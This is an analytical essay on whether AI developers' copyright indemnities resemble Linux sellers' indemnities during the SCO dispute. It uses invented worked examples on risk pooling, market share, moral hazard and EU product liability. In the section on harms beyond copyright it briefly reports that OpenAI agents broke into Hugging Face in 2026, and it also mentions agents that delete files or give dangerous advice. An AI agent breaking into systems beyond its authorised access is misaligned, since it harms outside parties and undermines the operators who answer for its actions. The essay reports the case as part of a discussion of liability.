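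In all four cases the user seems to have chosen what to imitate. Tesla allegedly wanted the look of the film, Rainbow had Pujols's photographs, and the Düsseldorf defendant started from the photographer's picture. The usual exclusions in AI sellers' indemnities would therefore probably have left the user to pay. SCO's later accusation against AutoZone was similar, because it alleged that the retailer itself had copied OpenServer code. None of these cases resembles Marlow's, in which an employee asked for safety advice and got passages from somebody's manual.

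The public record probably misses some claims. A rights holder might send a demand letter and settle without suing, and outsiders know about SCO's letters to Lehman Brothers only because Red Hat filed them in court. A lawsuit over a copied paragraph might also never mention that a model wrote it. Law360's *AI-Powered Architects Must Be Wary Of IP Risks* reports that experts have warned architects that AI-generated plans resembling existing buildings could infringe copyright, but the warning doesn't show that anyone has made such a claim. The lack of lawsuits against users is still informative. The first big suit over AI output dates from November 2022, when programmers alleged that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot reproduced their code. They sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not the companies whose software contained Copilot's code. SCO, by contrast, first sued users within a year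 of suing IBM.

### Ten thousand customers and one ruling

Suppose a developer has promised to indemnify 10,000 customers, and each claim costs it $2.21 million, as Marlow's lawsuit would. If each customer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a claim each year, independently of the others, the developer should expect an average of 10 claims a year. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from that average, is about 3.2 claims. The developer would face more than 20 claims in only about one year in 600.

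Now consider the case where the claims all come from a single ruling, which has a 1% chance of happening each year and would expose 10% of the customers, or 1,000, at once. The average is still 10 claims a year, but the developer would face none in most years and 1,000 in the year of the ruling.

| | Independent claims | One ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | 10 | 10 |
| Average cost a year | $22.1 million | $22.1 million |
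| Cost in an ordinary year | About $22 million | Nothing |
| Cost in the worst year of a hundred | About $40 million | $2.21 billion |

The developer can add $2,210 a year to each customer's bill and nearly always have enough after a few years if the claims are independent. But if one ruling decides them all, collecting enough at that price would take a hundred years, and the ruling could come in the first year.

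A coding assistant could expose many of a developer's 1,000 customers together by giving them the same copied function, which they then build into their products. A court could also hold that a model is itself an infringing copy, which would expose the customers who run it on their own machines, perhaps a tenth of the total. Ordinary output claims like Marlow's are more independent because each depends on its own prompt. A developer's promise to cover output is therefore easier to afford than a promise to cover every claim about how it trained the model.

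The $2.21 billion figure is probably too high even for this scenario, because it assumes that the developer pays for 1,000 separate defences. If the cases raised the same question, it might fight that question once for $20 million and spend $100,000 on each customer's particular facts. Its legal bill would then be $120 million. Adding $210,000 in damages for each customer brings the total to $330 million. (The ruling's probability and all the legal costs are invented.)

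### Who could pay

A company's insurance would not go far towards such a loss. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one person the paper spoke to put the figure much lower. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the paper that insurers lacked the capacity to cover the companies that build models. Cover of $300 million would pay for nearly all of the cheaper version of the scenario, but only 14% of the expensive one and a fifth of Anthropic's settlement. Claims Journal reported that by July 2026 interest was also growing in AI exclusions, which remove AI from a policy's cover.

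The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were instead considering using investors' money to settle claims. The $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 equalled about 12% of the $13 billion it raised that month. The Final Column's unofficial *AI Copyright Litigation Tracker* (2025) lists four instalments for the payment, the last due in September 2027. Anthropic could clearly bear one settlement of that size, but most companies that promised to protect Linux users could not have.

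A loss in the New York case would be a harder test. Statutory damages on 10.8 million works would be $8.1 billion at the $750 minimum, or $32.4 billion at the $3,000 a work that Anthropic paid. Both sums are probably far too high, partly because American law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work. The publishers want damages for each article, but if Stein treated each day's newspaper as a compilation of 100 articles (an invented figure), the number of works would fall to 108,000 and the minimum to $81 million. Publishers can also claim statutory damages only for works they registered in time, and Stein has already narrowed some of the claims.

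The developer's own liability matters to customers because a ruling that made them liable for using a model would probably also make the developer liable for training it, and the developer would have to pay for both out of the same money. Novell was in the opposite position, because the verdict that could have exposed its customers to liability concerned its own copyrights, and Novell won.

### The case that the parallel holds

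The company most like a 2003 Linux user is one that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. A company that uses ChatGPT never copies the model, which stays on the developer's machines. A company that runs the model itself loads it into memory, and under *MAI v. Peak* loading a program makes a copy. If an American court agreed with the Munich court that a model contains the works it memorised, the company would be copying those works every time it started the model. It would have to rely on fair use and pay for its own defence, since open-weight developers usually offer no indemnity. The main difference from the Linux case is that the claimant might own the copyright, which SCO did not.

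A letter like SCO's would be more dangerous to the companies receiving it under British law, which forbids a company to import an infringing copy for business, or possess one in the course of business, if it knows or has reason to believe that the copy infringes. If the Court of Appeal decides that a model can be an infringing copy of Getty's pictures, a letter from Getty might give British companies that knowledge.

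American claimants may also find it harder to hold developers liable for output. In 2026 the Supreme Court limited internet providers' contributory liability, or responsibility for helping someone else infringe, according to Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026). If courts decide that the person who types the prompt makes the copy, and apply the same limit to developers, a publisher whose manual turned up in Marlow's catalogue could sue only Marlow. German publishers wouldn't have this problem, because the Munich court held the developer responsible.

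AI copyright claimants may yet pursue users. SCO left Linux users alone for only ten weeks after suing IBM. AI claimants have targeted only developers for much longer, but most are still waiting for a first judgment. A claimant that had won against a developer could write to that developer's customers with a much stronger case than SCO had.

### The case that the parallel fails

SCO threatened users because Linux had no single owner who could pay on behalf of all of them. AI claimants can sue the one company that developed each model, which did the copying, holds the evidence and can sign a licence that covers every customer. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, told Stein that a robust market for AI training licences already exists. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, tracks which news publishers are suing AI companies and which are signing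 deals with them, and both groups are dealing with the developers.

Suing Marlow would be a poor investment by comparison. If the publisher's lawyers also cost $2 million, it would spend that to win at most $210,000, unless it could prove that Marlow copied wilfully or persuade the court to make Marlow pay its fees. The authors who sued Anthropic recovered about $3,000 for each of 482,000 books in one case. Customers of a hosted model probably don't infringe copyright just by using it, so a publisher couldn't send them all the same letter, as SCO did with Linux users. It would have to find each copied passage first.

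Without a shared question, a court victory also settles less. The jury's verdict for Novell protected every Linux user. If OpenAI beats The New York Times, other publishers can still bring their own claims, and if it loses, an American court may refuse to let it argue the same point again when the next claimant sues. A developer with a 90% chance of winning each of ten independent cases has only a 35% chance of winning them all. Real cases are less independent, since an appeals court's ruling binds the trial courts below it, but IBM's plan to let one judge settle the matter for everybody would work badly here.

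This makes the two situations less alike, but indemnity is no less useful. A customer of a hosted model faces a small chance of an ordinary lawsuit over something it published, and a developer can spread that kind of loss across thousands of customers. A company running downloaded weights faces a threat more like SCO's, and would usually have to buy indemnity from its support vendor.

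## Whether indemnity favours the largest sellers

A company that wants an indemnity has to find a seller that can afford to give one. If enough buyers insist on indemnities, they may all end up buying from a few rich sellers, even when smaller ones have better products.

Suppose a small Linux distributor has 50 customers that each pay it $10,000 a year. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance in any year of a lawsuit like Marlow Supply's, with $2 million in legal fees and $1 million in damages. On average, claims would cost the distributor $150,000 a year, or $3,000 a customer. A seller with 10,000 such customers would have the same average cost for each, but it could pay for 20 claims in a bad year out of its $100 million in revenue, whereas one claim would cost the small distributor six years' revenue. The small distributor has a 39% chance of facing at least one claim within ten years. A careful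 buyer would discount its promise, because the buyer still owes the judgment if the distributor goes bankrupt. (The revenue and the probability are invented.)

The conditions on an indemnity can also tie customers to the seller. HP and Novell both required a support contract and limited cover for modified code, so a customer that wanted to stay covered had a reason not to hire a smaller firm for support, switch distributions or change the software. Volunteers could not compete on these terms. Nobody at Debian, which volunteers maintain, could sign a contract promising to pay a customer's damages.

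Linux sellers were competing with Windows and Unix as well as with each other. According to IDC figures reported in Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC Windows Dominates Server Market* (2003), Windows had 55.1% of paid shipments of server operating systems in 2002, Linux 23.1% and Unix 11%. If large companies would not consider Linux without an indemnity, as DiDio argued, a few rich Linux sellers could have made the whole server market less concentrated by offering one, even if they squeezed out smaller distributors.

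That reply is weaker than it looks, because Linux reached 23.1% before any large seller offered an indemnity for it on servers. Linux also won customers mainly from Unix. In early 2006 an analyst quoted by LinuxInsider said it had taken more share from Unix than from Microsoft. Sun indemnified its Unix customers, so a buyer who moved from Sun's Solaris to Red Hat's Linux gave up an indemnity.

### Red Hat and SUSE before and after 2004

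Red Hat was far ahead of other distributors before SCO sued anyone. In mid-2000 Red Hat announced that IDC had credited it with 52.4% of worldwide Linux server shipments, more than three times its nearest competitor's share. Netcraft found that 72% of the almost 850,000 Linux websites that disclosed their distribution ran Red Hat's.

Estimates of Red Hat's market share in 2004 vary widely. Webster (2004), in *ServerWatch*, reported that analysts consistently put it above 75% of the North American enterprise market. Tyler's figure of up to 46% was probably for a broader market. The best figures for later years are for support revenue, which The Register pieced together from IDC's data in 2009. Red Hat earned $367 million in 2008, Novell $169 million and all other vendors $31 million. The 2007 shares can be calculated from the growth rates in the same article. *Who really has the most Linux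 users?* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2009) reported that Red Hat claimed 75% of the paid market in 2009, and that Novell responded with IDC figures putting Red Hat's share at 62%.

| Date | Red Hat | SUSE | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 52.4% | Under 17.5% | Linux server shipments | Red Hat |
| 2004 | Over 75% | Not given | North American enterprise Linux | Webster |
| 2007 | 70% | 24% | Support revenue | The Register |
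| 2008 | 65% | 30% | Support revenue | The Register |
| 2009 | 62% | 28% | Business Linux | Vaughan-Nichols |

Each measure counts something different, so the table can't show a precise trend. It does show that Red Hat kept a large lead while it refused to indemnify customers and its main rival offered to. Novell's promise began in January 2004, and Red Hat's only in 2006. Red Hat lost a little ground among websites during the first half of 2004, according to Linux Today's *Netcraft*. SUSE gained, but so did the volunteer projects Debian and Gentoo, with Gentoo growing fastest, and customers who left Red Hat for those two were not looking for an indemnity.

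The two leaders' combined share gives the worry more support. In 2000 they had less than 70% of shipments, but by 2008 Red Hat and Novell had 94.5% of Linux revenue and 90% of new subscriptions, according to IDC figures in HEXUS. Smaller distributors had lost ground over the years when indemnity became common. But by August 2003, a month before HP offered indemnity, computer makers had already agreed to get Linux mainly from leading distributions such as Red Hat and SUSE, according to *Linux Strategies and Solutions 2003* (2003). Distributors whose Linux HP and IBM did not ship with their servers were therefore already at a disadvantage.

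Revenue shares also leave out everyone who paid nothing. *Substituting RHEL with Free Alternatives* (Bodnar, 2004) explained that Red Hat published the source code of its enterprise product, so other people could remove its trademarks, compile the code and give away a near-identical system. Unpaid Linux made up 43.3% of server deployments in 2008, up from 41.4% in 2007. If IDC's figures cover the same servers, Red Hat and Novell were paid for about half of new Linux deployments. IT Pro's *Linux revenue set to top $1 billion in 2012* quoted IDC's Al Gillen as saying that customers thought unpaid Linux good enough for some less critical work.

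Unisphere Research's *IBM Open Source and LinuxLine Survey* (2006) gives a similar picture from the customers' side. It found that 46% of respondents used Red Hat's or SUSE's enterprise products, 19% used a mixture of those and other distributions, and 20% used only others, such as Debian or Ubuntu. Most of the rest did not run Linux, so nearly a quarter of Linux users had neither of the two leading products. The 434 respondents read a newsletter that IBM published about open source, so they were probably keener on Linux than most companies and may have been more comfortable without a big supplier. The survey also combined Red Hat and SUSE in one answer. SUSE had an indemnity and Red Hat was only just adding one, so the 46% can't show which promise customers preferred.

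### Why companies chose Red Hat

Software certification probably explains more of Red Hat's lead than indemnity does. A company running an Oracle database wants Oracle to support the database on the operating system the company uses, and software makers certify only the versions they have tested. Testing costs money, so they start with the most popular distribution, which makes it still more popular. Around 2008 the analyst Gordon Haff told Datamation that Red Hat had become the "go-to Linux for enterprise software certification". He saw little difference between Red Hat's and Novell's enterprise products, although by some counts Red Hat led 90% to 10%.

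Support is a less convincing explanation for Red Hat's lead over Novell. *Gartner Gives Novell, Red Hat Their Grades in Linux* (Morgan, 2006) reports that Gartner gave both companies a B for enterprise support in early 2006. Novell got better grades for its software stack, for managing different systems together and for keeping servers running when one machine fails. Red Hat got the better grade for its network of software partners and resellers, though only a B+ to Novell's B. Novell also offered an indemnity, yet it still trailed Red Hat by a wide margin.

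Red Hat's *Leading in enterprise Linux by the numbers* credits the company's success to the stable, supported product it launched in 2002 and to its engineers' prominent part in developing the kernel, and says being first had little to do with it. Red Hat would naturally prefer to credit its engineers, but Jim Lann, who ran internet systems for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, gave Datamation a similar reason. He had used Red Hat for years and trusted its security patches not to break his servers.

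Oracle's experience suggests that indemnity did not favour the richest sellers. Oracle entered the Linux market in 2006 with an indemnity and a version of Red Hat's own code. Datamation put Oracle's market value at $94.5 billion and Red Hat's at $3.5 billion. Yet in 2008 all commercial distributors other than Red Hat and Novell together earned only $31 million from Linux support. Oracle's promise did affect other sellers' customers, because Red Hat began to offer an indemnity soon afterwards.

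### Microsoft's indemnity as a weapon against Linux

Microsoft had more to gain than any Linux seller from making buyers care about indemnity. In late 2004 it widened its indemnity to cover the full cost of claims over patents, copyrights, trade secrets and trademarks. HP covered only claims by SCO, and Novell covered only copyright claims, with a cap. According to InternetNews, Microsoft's customers only had to notify it of a claim in writing, while Novell's also had to sign an addendum within ten days of purchase.

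Microsoft could offer broader terms partly because its employees wrote most of Windows. Novell's Linux came mostly from outside developers, so Novell knew less about the code it was vouching for. Competition over indemnity therefore favoured companies that owned their code. IDC's analysts called Microsoft's promise "undoubtedly the most complete" but said the company still had to persuade buyers that the promise was worth something. That was harder because, by Microsoft's own figures, only a handful of customers contacted it about such claims in a typical quarter, and many of those claims weren't valid.

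The analysts predicted that Linux sellers would have to match Microsoft only if indemnity began to influence which product buyers chose. Linux support revenue still grew 23.4% in 2008, so Microsoft's promise didn't stop companies from buying Linux. By 2011 Red Hat was covering patent claims too, and its chief executive, Jim Whitehurst, said customers no longer thought open-source software carried any special patent risk.

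### The covenant between Microsoft and Novell

On 2 November 2006 Microsoft and Novell announced a covenant not to sue each other's customers over patents. *Microsoft Makes Strong Financial Commitment to Novell's Linux* (Weiss and Enck, 2006) described an agreement lasting until January 2012 that would cost Microsoft close to $450 million. Microsoft paid Novell $240 million in advance for at least 350,000 SUSE subscriptions, or at most $686 each, which it could use or resell. Another $108 million was for the patent agreement. Microsoft would also spend $94 million on marketing and a joint sales force, and Novell would pay Microsoft at least $40 million over the five years. Novell (2006) published these details five days after the announcement, along with answers to the open-source community's questions.

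Microsoft's promise covered only people who paid for SUSE's enterprise product. Its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said he could give no such assurance for other distributions (Gillen, Bozman and colleagues, 2006, *Microsoft and Novell Reach Sweeping Agreement on Windows/SUSE Linux Enterprise Coexistence*). Microsoft also agreed not to make a similar subscription deal with another distributor for three years. Weiss and Enck of Gartner thought this strengthened SUSE against Red Hat and advised buyers who cared about patents to consider switching.

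The covenant favoured one seller much more directly than an indemnity would have. A small distributor could in principle offer a credible indemnity by buying insurance, as OSRM did with reinsurance. But only Microsoft could promise not to enforce Microsoft's patents, so the protection depended on which distributor Microsoft chose. Red Hat and SUSE users ran much the same code, but Microsoft promised not to sue SUSE's users and left Red Hat's uncertain.

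The evidence on what customers did is contradictory. In a survey commissioned by Microsoft and Novell, nearly all respondents favoured products that work well together (Microsoft, 2006), but almost anyone would agree with that, whether or not they would buy SUSE. In 2007 Yankee Group's annual survey found that the partnership was helping SUSE to gain at Red Hat's expense, according to OSNews' *Yankee Group*. But Galli's *Study* (2007) reported that Alfresco, an open-source software company, had surveyed more than 10,000 of its users that spring and found that Red Hat deployments had grown twice as fast as SUSE's since the deal. Alfresco's users were more likely than most to resent Microsoft, and an earlier Yankee survey had recruited from a Windows newsletter.

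Novell's Linux support revenue rose by 50.3% in 2008, or about $57 million, and The Register credited much of the rise to Novell's alliance with Microsoft. If Novell had spread Microsoft's $240 million evenly over five years in its accounts, that would have added $48 million a year. Customers may have chosen SUSE because Microsoft's salespeople offered them a subscription, or because it worked better with Windows. Roger Levy of Novell told Baseline that every major company with Linux also ran Windows and wanted the two to work together more closely. The revenue figures therefore can't separate the effect of the patent promise from that of the money and marketing that came with it.

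Red Hat's share of support revenue fell by about five percentage points in 2008, but its revenue grew by 14.8%. Datamation's *Has Microsoft's Patent Deal with Novell Hurt Red Hat?* (2011) concluded that the deal had affected the company little, if at all. The article relied heavily on Red Hat's chief executive, Jim Whitehurst, who had an interest in that conclusion, but the revenue figures support it.

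The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, was already revising the licence when the deal was announced. Version 3, released in June 2007, has two provisions aimed at such agreements. The first requires a company that distributes a program, or arranges for others to distribute it, and gives some recipients a patent licence to extend that licence to everyone who receives the program. Microsoft was handing out certificates for SUSE Linux, so it might have had to extend its patent promise to all users of any version 3 software included. The second bars distributors from paying a software company, based on how much they distribute, for patent protection that covers only their own customers. It exempts agreements made before 28 March 2007, so Novell could keep its deal.

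Microsoft replied that version 3 did not bind it and that its certificates would not cover software under that licence. The Linux kernel, the program at the centre of the dispute, stayed under version 2, so the provisions never applied to it, though they did apply to other software that distributors shipped with it. Version 3 may have discouraged other distributors from making similar deals, but Microsoft renewed its agreement with SUSE in 2011.

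The licence treats indemnities differently. Version 3 lets a distributor sell warranty protection, but if the distributor takes on extra liability, authors can require it to protect them from the consequences. The distinction is sensible because HP's promise to pay its customers' losses left Debian's users no worse off, whereas Microsoft's promise to leave SUSE's customers alone could make Debian's users look like the next targets.

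### IBM's patent pledge

In January 2005 IBM promised not to enforce 500 of its software patents against anyone developing or using open-source software, and other firms later pledged 29 more. The pledge was also a covenant not to sue, but nobody had to buy anything or sign an agreement to benefit from it.

Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman (2016), in *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy*, tested whether IBM's patent pledge encouraged start-ups to release open-source products. They followed 2,054 American software start-ups from 1999 to 2009 across 33 product markets, such as databases and network security. From press releases, they counted 242 cases in which a start-up released its first open-source product in a market. They compared markets in which IBM had pledged many relevant patents with those in which it had pledged few, giving more weight to patents with more claims, the numbered statements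 that define what a patent covers.

A 10% rise in pledged claims in a market was associated with 1% to 3% more entries by start-ups. The study's simplest model gives 1.6%, or about one extra entry every three years across all 33 markets, which together had about 22 entries a year. The effect of the whole pledge would be larger, since a 10% rise is a small part of it. The association was stronger in markets where new products built heavily on earlier inventions. In markets near the top of that range, a 10% rise was associated with 4% to 5.5% more entries.

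The increase in entries was also greater where a few firms owned most of the relevant patents. A 10% rise in claims went with 1.5% to 2.7% more entries in markets with highly concentrated patent ownership, and with 0% to 1.7% more in markets with little concentration. Concentration of sales made no significant difference, so the result doesn't show that the pledge helped start-ups most in markets with a few dominant sellers. The result for patent ownership is also fragile, because the gap almost vanished when the researchers allowed each market to have its own growth trend.

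The study doesn't show that the pledge alone caused the extra entries. IBM chose which patents to pledge, and it may have favoured markets that were about to grow anyway. Entry also rose in 2003 and 2004 in the markets where IBM later pledged the most. Wen and colleagues attributed this to IBM's other actions after SCO sued it, including its counterclaims, its support for the OSDL defence fund and its promise in August 2004 not to use its patents against the Linux kernel. They treated the pledge as a proxy for the whole strategy. They found no rise in start-ups' entry with proprietary products in the same markets, which suggests that the markets were not simply booming. However, 45% of the proprietary announcements had no product code and could not be assigned to a market.

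A pledge can help small sellers in a way that an indemnity can't. When HP indemnified its customers, a start-up selling open-source backup software gained nothing and had to compete with HP's better promise. When IBM made its patent pledge, the start-up and its customers got the same protection as IBM's customers. An indemnity also costs more as the seller gains customers. IBM's pledge cost it possible licence fees and the upkeep of the patents, and these costs were no higher with a million users than with a thousand.

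But the pledge only stopped IBM from suing over those patents. It paid nothing if SCO, Microsoft or anyone else sued, so a start-up's large customers might still have wanted an indemnity.

IBM had a commercial reason to pledge patents to open-source developers, because it sold hardware, proprietary software and services to companies that ran open-source systems. AI copyright claimants rarely have such a reason. A newspaper, for example, doesn't earn more when start-ups release new language models, so it has little to gain from promising not to sue them. An AI company can pledge its own patents, but that wouldn't protect start-ups from a newspaper's copyright claims.

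### Small developers and open-weight models

Linux customers could change support sellers and keep their software, because Red Hat, Oracle and the free rebuilders offered nearly the same code. But OpenAI's indemnity comes with a model that customers can get only from OpenAI or its partners, so a customer that prefers another developer's indemnity has to change models and test its product again.

TermScout's estimate that only a third of AI vendors indemnify customers for intellectual property claims fits the worry that small sellers can't keep up, but some of them do compete on these terms. In a webinar described in Open Source Initiative's *Covering your bases with IP Indemnity*, lawyers for Sourcegraph, which makes the coding assistant Cody, argued that an indemnity should benefit the end user and compared the company's terms favourably with competitors'. Sourcegraph could not fully assess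 the risk it was covering. Justin Dorfman, who managed its open-source community, said it was nearly impossible to know whether closed models such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's had trained on copyleft code, meaning code under licences like the GPL.

A pass-through indemnity reduces that problem for small firms that build on a large developer's model. Suppose Tideline, the invented maker of a catalogue-writing tool, has 50 customers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a $2.21 million claim. If Tideline promises to cover them all by itself, it should expect to pay $110,500 a year on average. If the developer would cover four out of five of those claims, the average falls to $22,100, and Tideline's chance of paying at least one claim in ten years falls from 39% to about 10%. Tideline still can't afford a single claim, so it would want insurance, but an insurer should charge much less for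 the smaller risk.

This narrows the gap between Tideline and a large software company selling a similar tool. It also makes the large developer's model more attractive to Tideline, which would bear the full $110,500 if it used an open-weight model with no indemnity. The open-weight model would have to save Tideline more than $88,400 a year, or $1,768 a customer, to be cheaper. The probabilities and the four-fifths share are invented. Pass-through terms can therefore help small companies that build products but hurt those that build models.

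The developer of an open-weight model can't easily solve this by promising to indemnify everyone. It often earns nothing from the people who download the model and doesn't know who they are, so it can't collect a premium, check that they kept the filters on or limit how many it protects. Airbnb and DoorDash use open-weight models anyway, but large companies can afford their own lawyers. Tideline might find it harder to persuade a cautious customer.

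A company that hosts a model can indemnify customers in the developer's place. It charges for each use, knows its customers and can impose conditions. IBM and Red Hat already do this for some models. If several hosts offered indemnity for the same open-weight model, customers could switch hosts without changing models, much as Linux customers could move from Red Hat to Oracle. A small developer could then reach cautious buyers without funding an indemnity itself, though the hosts would probably still be large companies.

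Competition authorities have focused more on who controls the resources for building models than on indemnities. In July 2024 the American, British and European authorities said in a joint statement that a few firms might control the specialised chips, computing power, data and expertise that developers need. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud companies and for others to get computing power and engineers. The cost of these resources is a much bigger obstacle for a new developer than an indemnity, because a firm has to train a competitive model before it has customers to indemnify.

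Indemnity could matter more where a cloud company sells both its own models and other firms' models. IBM caps its indemnity for outside models but not for its own Granite models, so a customer choosing between equally good models on its platform has a reason to pick IBM's. Microsoft generally refuses to cover outside models in Copilot Studio. Both companies can reasonably say that they know less about how other firms trained their models. IBM's cap is a better compromise than refusing coverage, because it limits the host's potential losses while still giving customers some protection.

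## Whether indemnity can cover harm beyond copyright

AI developers' indemnities cover little besides intellectual property. If a model gives dangerous advice, ranks job applicants by sex or deletes a client's files, the business that used it usually isn't indemnified. Sellers could cover these harms too, but copyright is unusually easy to indemnify.

In the Linux dispute, the sellers had supplied the disputed code and most customers only ran it. The threatened loss was money, so a seller that paid the damages and legal fees would have left its customer roughly as well off as before. The situation is similar when a model copies text from someone's book. The developer trained the model and built the filters, the customer usually contributes only a prompt, and American law limits the statutory damages for each work.

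### How the customer shapes the harm

Suppose Marlow Supply, the invented wholesaler, asks a model for safety advice on a table saw, and the model wrongly says that users can take off the blade guard for narrow cuts. Marlow prints the advice in its catalogue, and a buyer loses a finger. When the model copied a publisher's manuals, the developer was better placed than Marlow to spot the copying, but Marlow knows more about saws. Its employee may have described the wrong saw in the prompt, and a colleague who sells saws could have caught the error before printing. HP could inspect Linux once for all its customers, but an AI developer can't check each answer against the way each customer will use it.

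Paying Marlow's legal bills would not restore the buyer's lost finger. The award is also harder to predict than in a copyright case, because no schedule of statutory damages applies to injuries.

Discrimination can depend even more on the customer. Suppose Marlow fine-tunes a model on ten years of its own hiring decisions and uses it to rank applicants. If its managers preferred men, the model will probably favor men too. When a model copies a paragraph, lawyers can apply Amazon's fine-tuning exclusion by searching the customer's files for the text. But bias in a ranking may come partly from the original training, partly from Marlow's records and partly from Marlow's job description, and it may be impossible to separate these causes.

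Whether an indemnity can cover a data leak depends on how the leak happened. If hackers break into the developer's servers, the customer has done nothing wrong, so the case for an indemnity is about as strong as it is for copyright. The case is weaker if a customer like Marlow connects an assistant to its payroll files and lets every employee question it, because the mistake is then the customer's own.

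With agents, the customer also decides how much damage is possible. An agent that holds the company's bank password can do far more harm than one that can only read a stock list. This is the reasoning behind OpenAI's terms, which make customers responsible for what their agents do. The argument is weaker if an agent does something no sensible customer would have expected, and it gives no reason to make a stranger bear the loss. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face had no say in what those agents could reach.

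### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency of a protected party to take less care because somebody else will pay for the accident. Suppose that each year Marlow has a 10% chance of a $500,000 claim over bad safety advice. It could pay a specialist $20,000 a year to check the catalogue, which would cut the chance to 2%. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Cost to Marlow if it pays claims itself | Cost to Marlow if the seller pays | Seller's expected cost under an indemnity |
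|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow checks the catalogue | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Marlow doesn't check | $50,000 | Nothing | $50,000 |

Without an indemnity, Marlow hires the specialist and saves $20,000 a year overall. With a full indemnity, it saves $20,000 by not hiring one. A seller that expects this will add $50,000 to the price, so Marlow pays $50,000 a year when it could have paid $30,000, and more buyers get hurt.

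The seller could make Marlow pay part of each claim. Checking costs $20,000 a year and reduces expected claims by $40,000, so Marlow will do it only if it bears at least half of the loss. The seller could instead make checking a condition of the indemnity, as Amazon does with its filters. But Amazon runs the filters and can tell whether a customer has turned them off, while a seller can't easily tell whether Marlow's specialist read the page or only clicked "approve". This difference in what the seller can verify is a large part of why copyright is easier to indemnify.

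Moral hazard doesn't necessarily make an indemnity unworkable, because the indemnity wouldn't compensate Marlow for customers lost after the accident. If those lost sales came to more than $250,000, Marlow would have reason to hire the specialist even with a full indemnity.

### Outsiders and firms that cannot pay

The injured buyer signed no contract with the developer, so a clause making Marlow responsible for all use of the model would not stop the buyer from suing the developer. A developer's promise to cover Marlow would not ordinarily give the buyer a claim under that promise either. If Marlow went bankrupt first, the buyer might have trouble collecting, even though the developer was rich and had agreed to bear the loss.

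Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay what a court might order. Such a firm has too little reason to prevent large accidents. Suppose Tideline, the invented software firm, starts selling an agent that controls warehouse machinery. Tideline has $1 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million in harm. Testing that costs $100,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing $250,000 of expected harm a year. But Tideline can't lose more than its $1 million, so the testing reduces its owners' expected losses by only $5,000 a year. They would profit from it only if the firm had more than $20 million to lose.

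An indemnity from a large developer could get the victims paid, but it would give Tideline even less to lose. Compulsory insurance would work better if insurers could see whether Tideline did the tests. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium would be about $500,000 without testing and $250,000 with it, so spending $100,000 on tests would cut Tideline's premium by $250,000. If Tideline couldn't afford either premium, the insurance requirement would keep an underfunded firm from running dangerous machines, but it would also favour large sellers.

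### What European law changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* on liability for defective products (2024) deals with the outsider's problem directly. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and a company cannot use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person. Liability is no-fault, so the victim must prove that a defect caused the harm but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The directive's explanatory recitals state that software is a product even when customers use it over the internet, and that AI providers count as manufacturers.

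Suppose Tideline's agent drives a forklift into a worker in Germany. Tideline is a manufacturer because it sells the agent under its own name. The company that supplied the model may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, unless it shows that the defect came from Tideline's design. If both are liable, the worker can recover the full amount from either. Whichever pays can try to recover money from the other under national law, so an indemnity between them still matters. If Tideline had built the agent on a free model that a volunteer released outside any business, the volunteer would owe nothing, and Tideline would have nobody to share the cost with.

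A special rule lets a company that builds a small firm's software into its own product agree in advance not to seek repayment from that firm. A robot maker could therefore use Tideline's software and take on the whole risk itself, much as HP did for Linux.

The directive covers a narrower range of harm than its treatment of contracts might suggest.

| Harm | What the customer controls | Does the directive cover it? |
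|---|---|---|
| Injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Where and how people use the product | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Wrong advice | The question, the checking and who sees the answer | Only if it leads to injury or to damage to private property or data, and perhaps not even then |
| Discrimination | The data, the criteria and the final decision | No |
| Data leak | What it shares and who has access | No, though destruction of private data counts |
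| An agent's costly purchase | Access, spending limits and supervision | No, if the only loss is money |
| Damage to a business's equipment or files | Access and back-ups | No |

Marlow's injured buyer would have a hard case against the developer. The directive's recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, because it is not a product. A court would have to decide whether the bad advice was information or the behaviour of defective software. The developer would point out that the same sentence in a printed manual would not be covered. The buyer could reply that the software composed the advice, which a manual can't do, and that people expect the software to be designed to avoid dangerous mistakes.

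The rules on proof help people harmed by complicated systems. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the harm excessively hard to prove, the court must presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

Developers have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may remove that defence in some circumstances. The defence may not help them much, because the recitals make a manufacturer liable if it designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. Developers know that their models sometimes behave unexpectedly, even if they can't predict how. Courts will have to decide whether that general knowledge is enough to defeat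 the defence.

Products placed on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the old directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. But a substantial change to a product, including one made by a software update, counts as a new release. Each country also has to pass its own law to implement the new directive. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported that five days before the deadline the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament.

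### Proposals in Europe and America

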